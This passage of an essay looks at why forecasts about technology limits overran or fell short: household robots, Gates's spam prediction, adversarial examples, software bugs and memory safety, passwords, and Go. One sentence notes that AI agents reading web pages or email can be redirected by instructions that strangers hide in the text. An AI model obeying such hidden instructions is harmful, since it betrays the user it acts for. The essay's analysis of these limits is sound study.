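Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable collection of recordings exists for what hands feel. Videos show where fingers go but not how hard they press. The main alternative is to have a person control a robot remotely while a computer records every movement, so each hour of data takes at least an hour of somebody's work.

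The US company Physical Intelligence trained its first general robot model, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which is less than two years of a person's waking life. A year later another company, Generalist AI, reported 270,000 hours, or about 46 years of waking life. Children learn to button a coat in far less time than that, so the number of hours can't be the whole problem. Either the learning methods are much less efficient than a child's, or the recordings lack something a child has. Brooks believes that humanoid makers are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing, and that this will hold them back for at least ten years. If he is right, robots trained on far more of the same data won't become much more dexterous, and the rapid growth in recorded hours should soon test that.

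Self-driving cars could collect data more easily than household robots. A test driver could sit in the car and take over when necessary, and the car recorded the road on every trip. Self-driving taxis now record it while earning fares. Household robots are not yet useful enough to sell in large numbers, so they collect little experience in real homes, and this lack of experience keeps them from becoming useful.

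### Filmed robots and robots that people own

Humanoid robot companies post videos of their machines tidying rooms and folding clothes on their own. Brooks points out that when these companies show manipulation to visitors in person, a human operator controls the robot. He calls much of the rest "humanoid theater", because the homes in the videos are sets with wide, clear paths and nobody else around.

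At the start of 2026, the companies' plans for customers' homes also involved a remote operator. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* watched it take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, with an employee controlling it throughout. Using a remote operator is a reasonable way to address the data shortage, since the chore gets done and the recording can train the next version. But controlling a robot throughout a chore is much more help than Waymo's cars need, since Waymo's staff answer a question every 206 miles.

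Walking robots also have a safety problem. Factory robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Brooks's company solved a similar problem on an earlier two-armed robot by using the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, so that the arms could not drop quickly. Nobody has found an equivalent for legs. Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, but these aren't strong enough to help an old person out of bed. In mid-2026, Brooks knew of no robot that could repeatedly do even one task of this kind, such as helping someone wash or use the toilet.

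Brooks has sold competing robots for decades and is not a neutral judge. Some of his complaints also go too far. He wrote, for example, that humanoids could not get up after a fall, but several makers had already filmed them doing it. Still, people in the industry have made similar points. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of the start-up Weave Robotics, said at a trade event in late 2025 that humanoids were "not yet well defined products", which was far more candid than carmakers had been in 2016.

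The robots that work unaided in homes mostly clean floors. One of Brooks's former companies has sold 55 million of them. They succeed by avoiding nearly everything that makes housework hard. They stay on one level, have no hands, and are light and slow enough to bump into a chair without doing harm. Their owners clear jams, such as a sock caught in the brush.

Forecasts of household robots go back at least to a RAND panel in the 1960s, and new ones keep appearing. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects humanoids in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots within four years. Most would have to work without a human operator, because hiring a person to control each one would cost more than hiring a cleaner for a few hours a week.

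## Spam and manipulated inputs, where an opponent adapts

Spam changes in response to attempts to filter it, unlike road works and cluttered kitchens, which are hard for machines but don't adapt to them. When a filter starts blocking one kind of message, spammers write another, so a method that works on last year's mail may do little against this year's.

In January 2004 Bill Gates, who was also too optimistic about speech recognition, told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CBS News' *Gates*, he wanted proof of who had sent a message and described several ways to deter junk mail. The sender might have to solve a puzzle only a person could solve, or the sender's computer might have to do a calculation that was trivial for a few messages but impractical for millions. Strangers might instead put up a small sum, which the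 recipient would collect only if the message was unwanted. Gates expected payment to become the main method in the long run. Speaking of virus writers, he also wished that "the bad guys would just do the same stuff they did last year".

A Microsoft spokesman quoted in Datamation's *Gates Predicts Death of Spam* made a slightly weaker prediction, that spam would be "almost an afterthought" in a couple of years. Virus Bulletin's *Most-spammed sees end in sight* (2004) reported that in November Gates again hoped to have spam under control within two years. By then he was receiving about four million emails a day.

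### Checking who sent a message

Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. Microsoft's *Bill Gates Outlines Technology Vision to Help Stop Spam* (2004) proposed that each organisation publish a list of the machines that send its mail. The receiving server works out which organisation a message is supposedly from and checks whether the sending machine is on that organisation's list. If a message in a bank's name comes from an unlisted machine, it is probably forged.

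Microsoft merged this proposal with the similar Sender Policy Framework (SPF) to create Sender ID. In September 2004 the makers of a popular free spam filter refused to use it because of Microsoft's patent licence (Apache Software Foundation, *Apache projects unable to deploy Sender ID*, 2004). The group trying to agree on a standard closed the same month. Hardie (2004), announcing the closure, thought its members would do better to gain experience of using the schemes. SPF then spread without Microsoft's version. Kucherawy (2012), in *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments*, found SPF records for 40 per cent of the million most popular domains and 54 per cent of another sample. Fewer than 3 per cent of the records specified Sender ID.

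Identity checks make forgery harder, but a spammer can register a new domain and publish an accurate list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Many did so within months. *Spammers Are Also Adopting SPF Standard* (2004), a press release from the security company CipherTrust, reported that 34 per cent more spam than legitimate mail was passing the check. There was nearly twice as much spam as legitimate mail at the time, so if CipherTrust's customers received a typical mix, any single spam message was still less likely to pass than a legitimate one. The check also lets a filter track each domain's behaviour, which is pointless when anyone can forge a domain's name. Since 2024 Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, so this part of Gates's plan arrived about twenty years after he proposed it.

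### Charging for each message in computing time

Microsoft thought that five or ten seconds of computing per message might be enough to ruin a spammer. In the best-known scheme, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address and the time with a number, puts the result through a scrambling function, and keeps trying new numbers until the output starts with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient's computer can check the answer by running the function once.

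Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, a paper from September 2004, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day, so reducing spam to 1 per cent of that meant allowing 250 million. Viruses had already infected about a million computers at a time, and spammers could make such machines solve the puzzles without their owners noticing. Each machine could then send only 250 messages a day, and since a day has 86,400 seconds, each puzzle would have to take

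86,400 ÷ 250 ≈ 346 seconds

With Microsoft's ten-second puzzle, the same million machines could have sent 8.6 billion messages a day, about a third as many as all legitimate senders combined.

A puzzle that took nearly six minutes per message would have stopped a lot of ordinary mail. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists, but people tend to switch on a computer and send several at once. The puzzle would have limited each computer to 250 messages a day, or about 11 an hour, and the records of a large British internet provider showed that this would have affected 13 per cent of its customers. A looser limit that Laurie and Clayton worked out, meant only to make spam unprofitable for someone who bought their own computers, would still have affected 5 per cent. They wanted the gap between what honest users need and what spammers can manage to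 be a factor of many thousands, but it was between four and eight.

Microsoft released a version anyway. Its *How to Enable or Disable Outlook E-Mail Postmark Validation* describes the feature as a way to stop filters from blocking legitimate mail, a much narrower goal than ending spam. Microsoft dropped it a few years later, according to its *Discontinued features and modified functionality in Outlook 2010*.

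Puzzles for people had a simpler weakness, which was that spammers could hire cheap labour to solve them. Clayton (2004), in *A Very Deeply Cynical (But I Venture To Suggest Entirely Damning) Appraisal*, put the going rate in southern India at 11 cents an hour, or about a twentieth of a cent per puzzle.

### Charging money

Clayton's talk also considered charging real money for email. A payment system has running costs and attracts thieves. Every receiving server would have to check that nobody had already spent the token attached to a message, and thousands of internet providers would have to settle accounts with one another. Hijacked computers were again the worst problem, because a machine could send 30,000 messages before anyone noticed. Either its owner would have to pay a large bill for somebody else's crime, or the spammer could send mail free.

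Goodmail came closest to a working scheme. It charged companies to guarantee delivery and shared the money with email providers such as AOL and Yahoo. Unlike in Gates's idea, the sender paid even when the recipient was glad to have the message. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that providers would earn more by blocking too much mail and would have less reason to improve their filters. Goodmail closed in February 2011, after better filtering had removed most of the reason to pay for it. Atkins, who ran an anti-spam consultancy, thought in *Goodmail Shutting Down* (2011) that it had struggled because companies that sent wanted mail were reaching the inbox without it.

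### Whether filters solved the problem

Nobody measures all the world's email, and each of these figures comes from a security company that sees mainly its own customers' mail.

| Period | Share of email that was spam | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2003 | 42% | Brightmail |
| January 2004 | 60% | Brightmail |
| 2004, average | 73% | MessageLabs |
| 2004, average | 77% | MX Logic |
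| 2005, average | 68% | MX Logic |
| 2025 | 45% | Kaspersky |

Spam was still rising when Gates made his prediction, and 21 years later it was nearly half of all email (Kaspersky, 2026). Brightmail's figures appear in InternetNews' *The Deadly Duo* (2004), MessageLabs' in a report by the Pew Internet & American Life Project, and MX Logic's in CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*.

Very little spam now reaches anyone. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent 97,781 spam messages through eleven products in May 2026. The best eight missed between 12 and about 100 each, and blocked none of 1,177 legitimate messages. These products may be better than average, since half of those tested chose to keep their results private. A filter could also wrongly block as many as one legitimate message in 400 and still plausibly make no mistakes in a sample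 of 1,177. Rspamd, a free product, did much worse than the best eight, catching only 68 per cent of the spam and blocking 39 legitimate messages.

Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reports a similar figure for Gmail, which has more than 2.5 billion users: it blocks over 99.9 per cent of spam. If 45 per cent of mail is spam and a filter stops 99.9 per cent of it, a person receives less than one spam message per 1,000 legitimate ones. In 2003, a test cited by Laurie and Clayton found about 60 per 1,000 with the best commercial filters. Google's figure may overstate Gmail's accuracy, because spam that neither the filter nor the user recognises won't count as a miss.

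When Gates's deadline passed in January 2006, the analyst Maurene Caplan Grey told CRN that Gates had been right because filters had made spam manageable. Scott Chasin of MX Logic replied that everyone was still paying to deliver spam, defend against it and keep up with spammers' changing tactics. Chasin had an interest in the problem because his company sold filters, but users' complaints supported him. In Pew's early 2005 survey, 67 per cent of email users said spam had made being online unpleasant or annoying. That was down ten points from a year before, even though the volume of spam had grown, which suggests that filters were already helping.

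Grey's defence fits later years much better. In July 2015 Google put spam at less than 0.1 per cent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox, so for ordinary users of a good service the limitation had ended by then at the latest. By that measure, Gates's two-year forecast has an overrun ratio of just under 6. But a month after Davos Gates had said that his proposals would "put spammers out of business", and by that standard the case is censored at nearly 23 years, with a ratio of at least 11. Chasin's costs also remain, since providers still have to receive and examine an enormous amount of unwanted mail. Spammers keep sending it because sending is so cheap. In 2004 Laurie and Clayton estimated that one sale per 33,000 messages, at a profit of $1.67, was enough to make spam pay.

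The most harmful messages are also the least like traditional spam. Răileanu and Luca describe a fake purchase order that passed every identity check. It probably came from a hijacked business account, so the checks verified the account but not the person using it.

### Small changes that fool a network

Image recognition faces such opponents too, though so far mostly in laboratories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*.

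Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained a year later why tiny changes can have such large effects. Suppose a program scores how dog-like a picture is by multiplying each of its *n* colour values by a weight of either +*w* or −*w* and adding up the results. An opponent who knows the weights can shift every value by a small amount *ε* in whichever direction lowers the score. Because every shift lowers it, the score falls by *n* × *w* × *ε*. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only √*n* × *w* × *ε*. A picture of 32 by 32 points with three colours has 3,072 values, so the opponent's change moves the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far as equally faint random noise. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave like one over very small changes. A network can therefore cope well with blurry and grainy pictures and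 still fail on nearly every picture that has been deliberately altered.

*Robust accuracy* measures this. For a network *f*, it is the share of test pictures *x*, with correct label *y*, for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every change *δ* that moves no colour value by more than *ε*

Ordinary accuracy is the same measure with *ε* set to zero. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the opponent may change each one by up to 8.

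Testers cannot try every possible change to an input, so they search for one that fools the network. If the search fails, the network may be robust or the search may be poor, so a measured score is only an upper limit on robustness. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences from one leading conference and found that seven had mainly made the search harder without removing the weakness. When they adapted their search, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly. Two years later Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, including several that their inventors had tested against adaptive attacks.

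### Training on altered pictures

The defence that has held up best is *adversarial training*, which Madry and colleagues developed in 2017. For each training picture, the program searches for the permitted change that increases the network's error most. It then adjusts the network to name the altered picture correctly, and repeats the search because the adjustment changes which alterations fool the network. With seven search steps per picture, training takes roughly eight times as much computation as normal. It also makes the network less accurate on unaltered pictures. Madry and colleagues' network named 87 per cent of them correctly, compared with 95 per cent for the same design with normal training.

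The scores below are each year's best results on RobustBench, a public ranking of neural networks tested against a standard set of attacks. In 2021, forecasters tried to predict future best scores.

| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 87% | 44% |
| 2019 | 90% | 60% |
| 2020 | 91% | 66% |
| 2021 | 92% | 67% |
| 2023 | 93% | 71% |
| 2024 | 94% | 75% |

Most of the gains came from larger networks and more training pictures, including millions made by image generators. Progress was quick in 2019 and 2020, then slowed to two or three points a year. The defence still lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, of which networks without this training were getting more than 99 per cent right by 2021. Perfect robustness is probably the wrong target, because some permitted changes make a picture the size of a postage stamp look like something else to a person. Bartoldson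 and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people would score about 90 per cent. By that measure, the best network was still about 15 points short, and the limitation had lasted at least eleven years.

Email filters look far better than this partly because they face an easier test. The 97,781 messages in the May 2026 comparison were mass mailings, and nobody had studied a particular product and written them to defeat it. A filter's maker can also keep the details secret, change them within hours and take the sender's history into account. The CIFAR-10 test assumes that the opponent knows everything about the network and that the network can't change. But a spammer can rewrite the whole message, while the opponent in the CIFAR-10 test may only make changes to a picture that are too small to notice.

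In both cases, opponents adapt to the defence, so it can score better on average and still have many weaknesses they can exploit. More data and computing power helped with unaltered pictures, but helped much less once an opponent could choose the picture. AI agents that read web pages and email for someone have the same weakness, because strangers can hide instructions in the text.

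## Software errors and passwords, where partial fixes existed but problems remained

Attackers often break into computers by exploiting programming mistakes made years earlier or by using stolen passwords. Partial remedies for both weaknesses have existed for decades. Predictions that programming errors would nearly disappear date back to 1954.

### FORTRAN and the end of debugging

Solving a problem on a computer in 1954 took four steps. People analysed the problem and planned the calculation, turned the plan into machine instructions (coding), looked for mistakes (debugging), and had the machine run the program. In a preliminary report, IBM (1954) proposed leaving the coding to a program called FORTRAN, which would translate formulas in near-mathematical notation into instructions for the company's 704 computer. IBM wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

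IBM based its savings estimate on what customers were spending. Of every dollar, less than 25 cents paid for analysis and planning, more than 25 cents for people to code and debug, about 25 cents for machine time spent on debugging, and about 25 cents for the final run. Without coding and debugging, solving a problem would cost less than half as much.

Coding in that sense did nearly disappear, and few programmers now write machine instructions by hand. Debugging remained, because FORTRAN prevented mistakes in translating the plan but not in the plan itself. It also made new mistakes possible. IBM warned in its report that people easily forget to close a bracket in a long formula, and suggested numbering the brackets by hand to check. FORTRAN also dropped the remainder when it divided one whole number by another, so 7 divided by 2 gave 3. A programmer who wanted 3.5 would get the wrong answer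 from a valid program, and the translator could not detect the mistake.

IBM's 1954 report gave no deadline for its prediction, so the prediction has no overrun ratio. In a later FORTRAN primer, IBM stated the more modest aim of cutting programming time substantially and minimising the chance of human error.

### Dijkstra's forecast for the 1970s

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave the lecture *The Humble Programmer* (1972) when he received the Turing Award, the top prize in computing. He expected that "well before the seventies have run to completion" programmers would be able to build the kind of systems that were then straining their ability, with a few per cent of the labour, and that these systems would be "virtually free of bugs". He called this one possible future, so it was less of a promise than Gates's forecast about spam, but he gave six arguments that it was feasible.

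One was that testing can show that a program has bugs but can't show that it has none. Consider a program that adds two numbers of 32 binary digits each. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 585 years. Dijkstra wanted programmers to develop a proof alongside the program instead. For a loop that adds up a list, the proof could go like this:

1. Before each step, the total equals the sum of the items already covered.
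2. Each step adds the next item, so this stays true.
3. Each step leaves one fewer item to cover, so the loop must end.
4. When it ends, the total is the sum of the whole list.

This works only if programs are simple enough to reason about, and Dijkstra wanted programmers to write only such programs. He also thought that good use of abstraction could keep the mental effort proportional to a program's length, while others believed that it grew with the square of the length.

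If the deadline was the end of 1979, the promised time was about seven years. Large systems still have many bugs 54 years after the prediction, so this is a censored case, with a ratio of actual to promised time of at least 7.7.

Dijkstra had already explained much of the delay in the same lecture. Computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, and people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion. He warned that programming would remain very difficult even with better tools, because programmers would then take on problems that had been too hard for them before. This explains why better tools didn't reduce the total number of bugs, but it doesn't fully excuse the forecast, which was about systems of the size people were building in 1972.

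### The cost of proof

Proving software correct also took a lot of work. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. Designing and writing its roughly 8,700 lines of C code took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that others could reuse. At the same rate, proving five million lines correct would take more than 11,000 person-years. Dijkstra had hoped that proof would make programming cheaper because programmers would no longer waste time debugging.

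A proof also shows only that a program matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that warns doctors when a dose exceeds the limit for the patient's weight. If nobody mentions that some scales measure in pounds, the program can satisfy every written requirement and still miss an overdose.

### Brooks's forecast that no single invention would be enough

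Fred Brooks (not the roboticist Rodney Brooks) predicted in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

He divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulty is working out precisely what the program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental difficulties come from expressing that design in a form a machine can run, such as awkward languages or long waits for test results. If accidental work takes up a share *a* of all effort, removing it completely makes programmers more productive by a factor of

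1 ÷ (1 − *a*)

A tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least 0.9. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages such as FORTRAN with at least a fivefold gain, which by this formula means they removed about 80 per cent of the earlier effort. He doubted that nine-tenths of the remaining effort was accidental.

He also gave reasons why the essential part would stay hard. A program has to conform to rules, such as tax laws, that people made for their own purposes and keep changing. Customers don't know exactly what they want until they have tried a version of it. Brooks therefore expected more from building quick prototypes and buying finished software than from proving programs correct.

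Brooks's forecast seems to have come true. According to a comment in a forum thread started by benterix, *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks said at a 2007 panel that there had been no tenfold gain in productivity by 1996, and named object-oriented programming as the most likely candidate since then. He was judging his own forecast, but no obvious counterexample from those ten years comes to mind. The forecast also allowed for a lot of progress, because he expected that many improvements together could bring a tenfold gain.

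His broader claim that building software "will always be hard" has no deadline, and AI is a better test of it than anything available in 1996. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, people spent longer reviewing changes, left more comments and sent a larger share back for revision.

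This roughly follows from Brooks's arithmetic when a tool speeds up only part of the work. It may not last if AI takes over more of the reviewing. Brooks also recommended prototypes to help customers find out what they want, and AI makes prototypes easier to build, so customers can find out much sooner.

### Buffer overflows and the languages that prevent them

Some errors lasted for decades even though programmers knew how to prevent them. A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as 16 characters for a user's name. C doesn't automatically check that the name fits. If someone enters 40 characters, the last 24 can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Often this includes the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when it finishes the current piece of code. An attacker can enter a name that replaces this address, so that the processor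 jumps to instructions the attacker chose.

A language can prevent this by checking that each position is inside the buffer before using it. Tony Hoare's team at the British company Elliott Brothers built such checks into a compiler for the language ALGOL in the early 1960s, about a decade before C appeared. Java and Python also make these checks. But the checks take time, and programs in most safe languages also had to pause now and then to clear out unused memory, which made these languages a poor choice for operating systems.

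Rust, whose first stable version came out in 2015, mostly removed that objection. Its compiler tracks which part of a program is responsible for each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use a piece after releasing it. But by then companies were using decades' worth of code written in C and its successor C++. Rewriting it all would have been very expensive and introduced new bugs. Dijkstra had expected resistance from users who thought their old programs too important to rewrite, and had complained of "the curse of compatibility".

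Google took a cheaper approach with Android, its phone operating system, leaving most of the old code alone and writing more of the new code in safe languages. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues that this works quickly because programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so new code contains a large share of those that remain. Memory errors made up 76 per cent of Android's security flaws in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024. Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reports that the share fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to under 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the lower share wasn't just the result of people finding more flaws of other kinds.

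Vander Stoep estimated that Android's C and C++ code had historically contained about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines. The five million lines of Rust had one known flaw, or 0.2 per million, and Google caught it before release. A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code. But even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

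Rust is not completely safe either. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used an AI scanner to find memory errors in the library that comes with the language. Some could affect a program written entirely in safe Rust, because the library relies on unsafe code. In some cases, that code failed to handle another piece of code stopping abruptly.

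### Passwords and the problem of moving together

Google could start using Rust on its own, but replacing passwords requires websites and their users to change together. In February 2004, a month after predicting the end of spam, Bill Gates told a security conference in San Francisco that "people are going to rely less and less on passwords". He pointed out that people reused them and wrote them down. Microsoft was then working with the security company RSA on a small device that displayed a new login code every minute.

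Customers have little reason to carry a login device that few sites accept, and sites have little reason to accept one that few customers own. Passwords cost nothing, work on any computer, and need no cooperation between sites. Bonneau, Herley and colleagues compared 35 alternatives in *The Quest to Replace Passwords* (2012) and found none that kept all the advantages of passwords. Many were more secure, but nearly all were harder to introduce.

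Passkeys got round part of this problem because people already owned the device. In 2022 Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed to expand their support for a common standard on phones and computers. It works like this:

1. The user's device creates a pair of matching keys for a site. It gives the site the public key and keeps the private one secret.
2. When the user signs in, the site sends a random number.
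3. The user unlocks the device, for example with a fingerprint, and the device signs the number with the private key.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

Thieves who break into a site that uses passkeys find only public keys, which cannot be used to sign in. Passkeys also do not work on fake sites, because the device ties each one to the real site's address.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, published figures in October 2025 from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 93 per cent of their accounts could use a passkey, 36 per cent had one, and 26 per cent of sign-ins used one. These companies had promoted passkeys heavily, so the share across all websites was probably much lower. Many accounts still have a password in case the owner loses the phone that holds the passkey, and an attacker can steal that password.

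Gates was right about the direction, but he gave no deadline, so his forecast has no overrun ratio. Nearly 23 years later, passwords are still a common way to sign in.

### What AI had changed by late 2026

By 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at some leading companies. In April Google said AI generated 75 per cent of its new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026), with engineers approving the results. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's new production code, according to a June report (Ghosh, *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*, 2026). On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, AI agents started more than 40 per cent of proposed changes in September, up from 17 per cent in March (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026).

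AI also finds security flaws. Microsoft credits it with much of the recent increase in the number the company fixes each month.

| Month | Flaws Microsoft fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Typical month in late 2025 | About 100 |
| July 2026 | About 570 |
| August 2026 | About 620 |
| September 2026 | 973 |
| October 2026 | More than 1,400 |
| November 2026 | 1,093 |

The July and August figures appear in Schneier's *Microsoft's Patching* (2026), the September figure in Greig's *Microsoft posts nearly 1,000 bugs for Patch Tuesday* (2026), and the others in Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). Many of these flaws had probably been there for years, so the figures don't mean that Windows suddenly got worse. Schneier, a security expert, expects the monthly count to keep rising as AI gets better at finding flaws and then to fall as it runs out of them, though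 he gives no dates.

There is some evidence that a program can run low on flaws that current tools can find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked the code. A better model might still find more, and very little software gets as much scrutiny as curl.

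Elsewhere, 21 large organisations found 142 per cent more serious flaws in April 2026 than the 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from greater spending on the search. It was more confident that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in turning known flaws into working exploits.

Fixing a flaw also helps attackers, who can find it by comparing the old and new versions of a program. Schneier says AI does this so well that users now have to install updates immediately, but many don't. Greig reported that in September more than 22,000 corporate email servers still lacked fixes for flaws that attackers already had code to exploit. So far there is no sign of a surge in attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. In *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, Childs (2026) counted only one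 such flaw under active attack among the roughly 1,090 in Microsoft's November release.

AI should also make it easier to prove programs correct. It already writes long mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and proofs about programs use much the same tools. That weakens the old objection that proofs take too much work, but not the objection that specifications are hard to write. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state and mathematicians agree on what it means, while a full specification of a web browser would be enormous and would change with every release. Some useful properties are easy to state, though, such as that a program never writes outside its buffers. Easier proofs could therefore eliminate memory errors long before they eliminate errors in general.

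Whether all this ends the limitation depends on how fast the amount of software grows. If AI halves the flaws per line while companies write three times as much code, the total number of flaws rises by half. Dijkstra's warning about growing ambitions suggests they will write a lot more. But AI can recheck every line as often as someone will pay for it, which human reviewers never could. Old, widely used programs with active maintainers will probably become much safer within a few years. The outlook is less certain for new code that nobody has read and for old machines whose owners don't install the fixes.

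## Limits that experts called lasting and that fell quickly

Dijkstra, Gates and Musk expected limitations to end much sooner than they did. Other forecasters made the opposite mistake, saying that computers would be unable to do something for decades, or ever, only a few years before they did it. The best-known doubter correctly predicted a delay but misidentified its cause.

### Dreyfus and the digital computer

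In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) saw the same pattern across the young field of early success, bold claims and then a stall. The chess program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960 and had not improved since. That same year, after building a program that proved schoolbook geometry theorems, Herbert Gelernter predicted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not.

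Dreyfus blamed the way these programs handled context. Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but on a particular day the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner may matter more. A program that checks every such fact never finishes, and a program with a fixed list will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. He found a similar problem in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, whether capturing it would expose a king, and who is winning. Some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. People work out only as much of this as the move requires, but a program has to use a crude definition of danger or loop through these questions without reaching an answer.

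This explained well why handwritten rules fail, and Cyc's builders later ran into the same endless exceptions. Dreyfus also noticed that programs imitating human rules of thumb did no better than plainer ones. A program by Hao Wang that used no rules of thumb proved all 52 of the Logic Theorist's theorems in under five minutes.

He mistakenly extended the argument to all digital computers. He thought they could handle chess and Go "to only a small extent", and called everyday language and the recognition of varied patterns "totally intractable". He thought significant progress would require an entirely different sort of machine, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. Digital computers have since beaten the best players at both games, translated whole documents and named the objects in photographs.

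Most of these successes came from neural networks, which Dreyfus's defenders can cite in his favor. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that would work with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose parts would have no simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of a neural network. But Dreyfus also wrote that machines with this flexibility could not be digital, and neural networks run as programs on ordinary digital computers.

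Dreyfus set no dates, so his forecast has no overrun ratio. The limits he described did not fall quickly, and a computer did not beat the world chess champion in a match until 1997, 32 years later. Some of his narrower claims failed sooner. He wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to a program from MIT. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) made fun of his argument that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. A robot at Bell Labs was playing it by the late 1980s.

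### Go, from a hundred years to nineteen

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quoted him and explained why Deep Blue's method would not work for Go.

A chess player has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 200. Looking 14 moves ahead therefore means

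35¹⁴ ≈ 4 × 10²¹ sequences in chess, but 200¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10³² in Go

Even with shortcuts that discard most Go positions, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half for each move. The search would not have helped much anyway, because the program could not tell which resulting positions were good. A chess program can judge a position by adding up the values of the pieces, such as 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen, and adjusting for where they stand. In Go, all the stones are alike, and a single new one can let the opponent capture a player's large enclosure.

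Programmers tried to write down what good Go players see. David Fotland's program, one of the strongest, recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten moves per turn. This kept the number of moves manageable, but the program often chose the wrong ones. Hut thought a reasonably intelligent person could beat any existing program after a few months of learning the game.

In the mid-2000s Go programs began to use Monte Carlo search, which judges a position without a formula by finishing the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counting the wins. IEEE Spectrum (2014) called a computer champion possible because a program had beaten a world-class professional without a handicap in 2009, though on a small board. On the full board, programs still needed a head start of several stones. In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the best programs, told *Wired* that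 winning without a head start would take "maybe ten years", but said he did not like making predictions.

It took less than two. AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. It had already won all but one of 495 games against other programs, according to Scientific American. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players in the world, by four games to one. It added two neural networks to Monte Carlo search:

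1. One network, trained on millions of positions from strong players' games, gives each possible move a probability. The program spends most of its search on the likely ones.
2. Another network, trained on games the program played against itself, estimates the chance of winning from a position.
3. When the search reaches a new position, the program averages this estimate with the result of one quick playout.
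4. It uses that average to update its opinion of the moves that led there, searches the promising ones further, and finally plays the move it has searched most.

If only five moves per turn look plausible, there are about 6 billion sequences of 14 moves instead of 10³². Fotland's rules had narrowed the choice about as much, but AlphaGo's network kept much better moves and could improve with more games, without anyone writing more rules. The other network judged positions, a skill that programmers had never managed to put into a formula. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that chess and Go call for "global intuition and detailed counting out", and AlphaGo had a workable substitute for the intuition.

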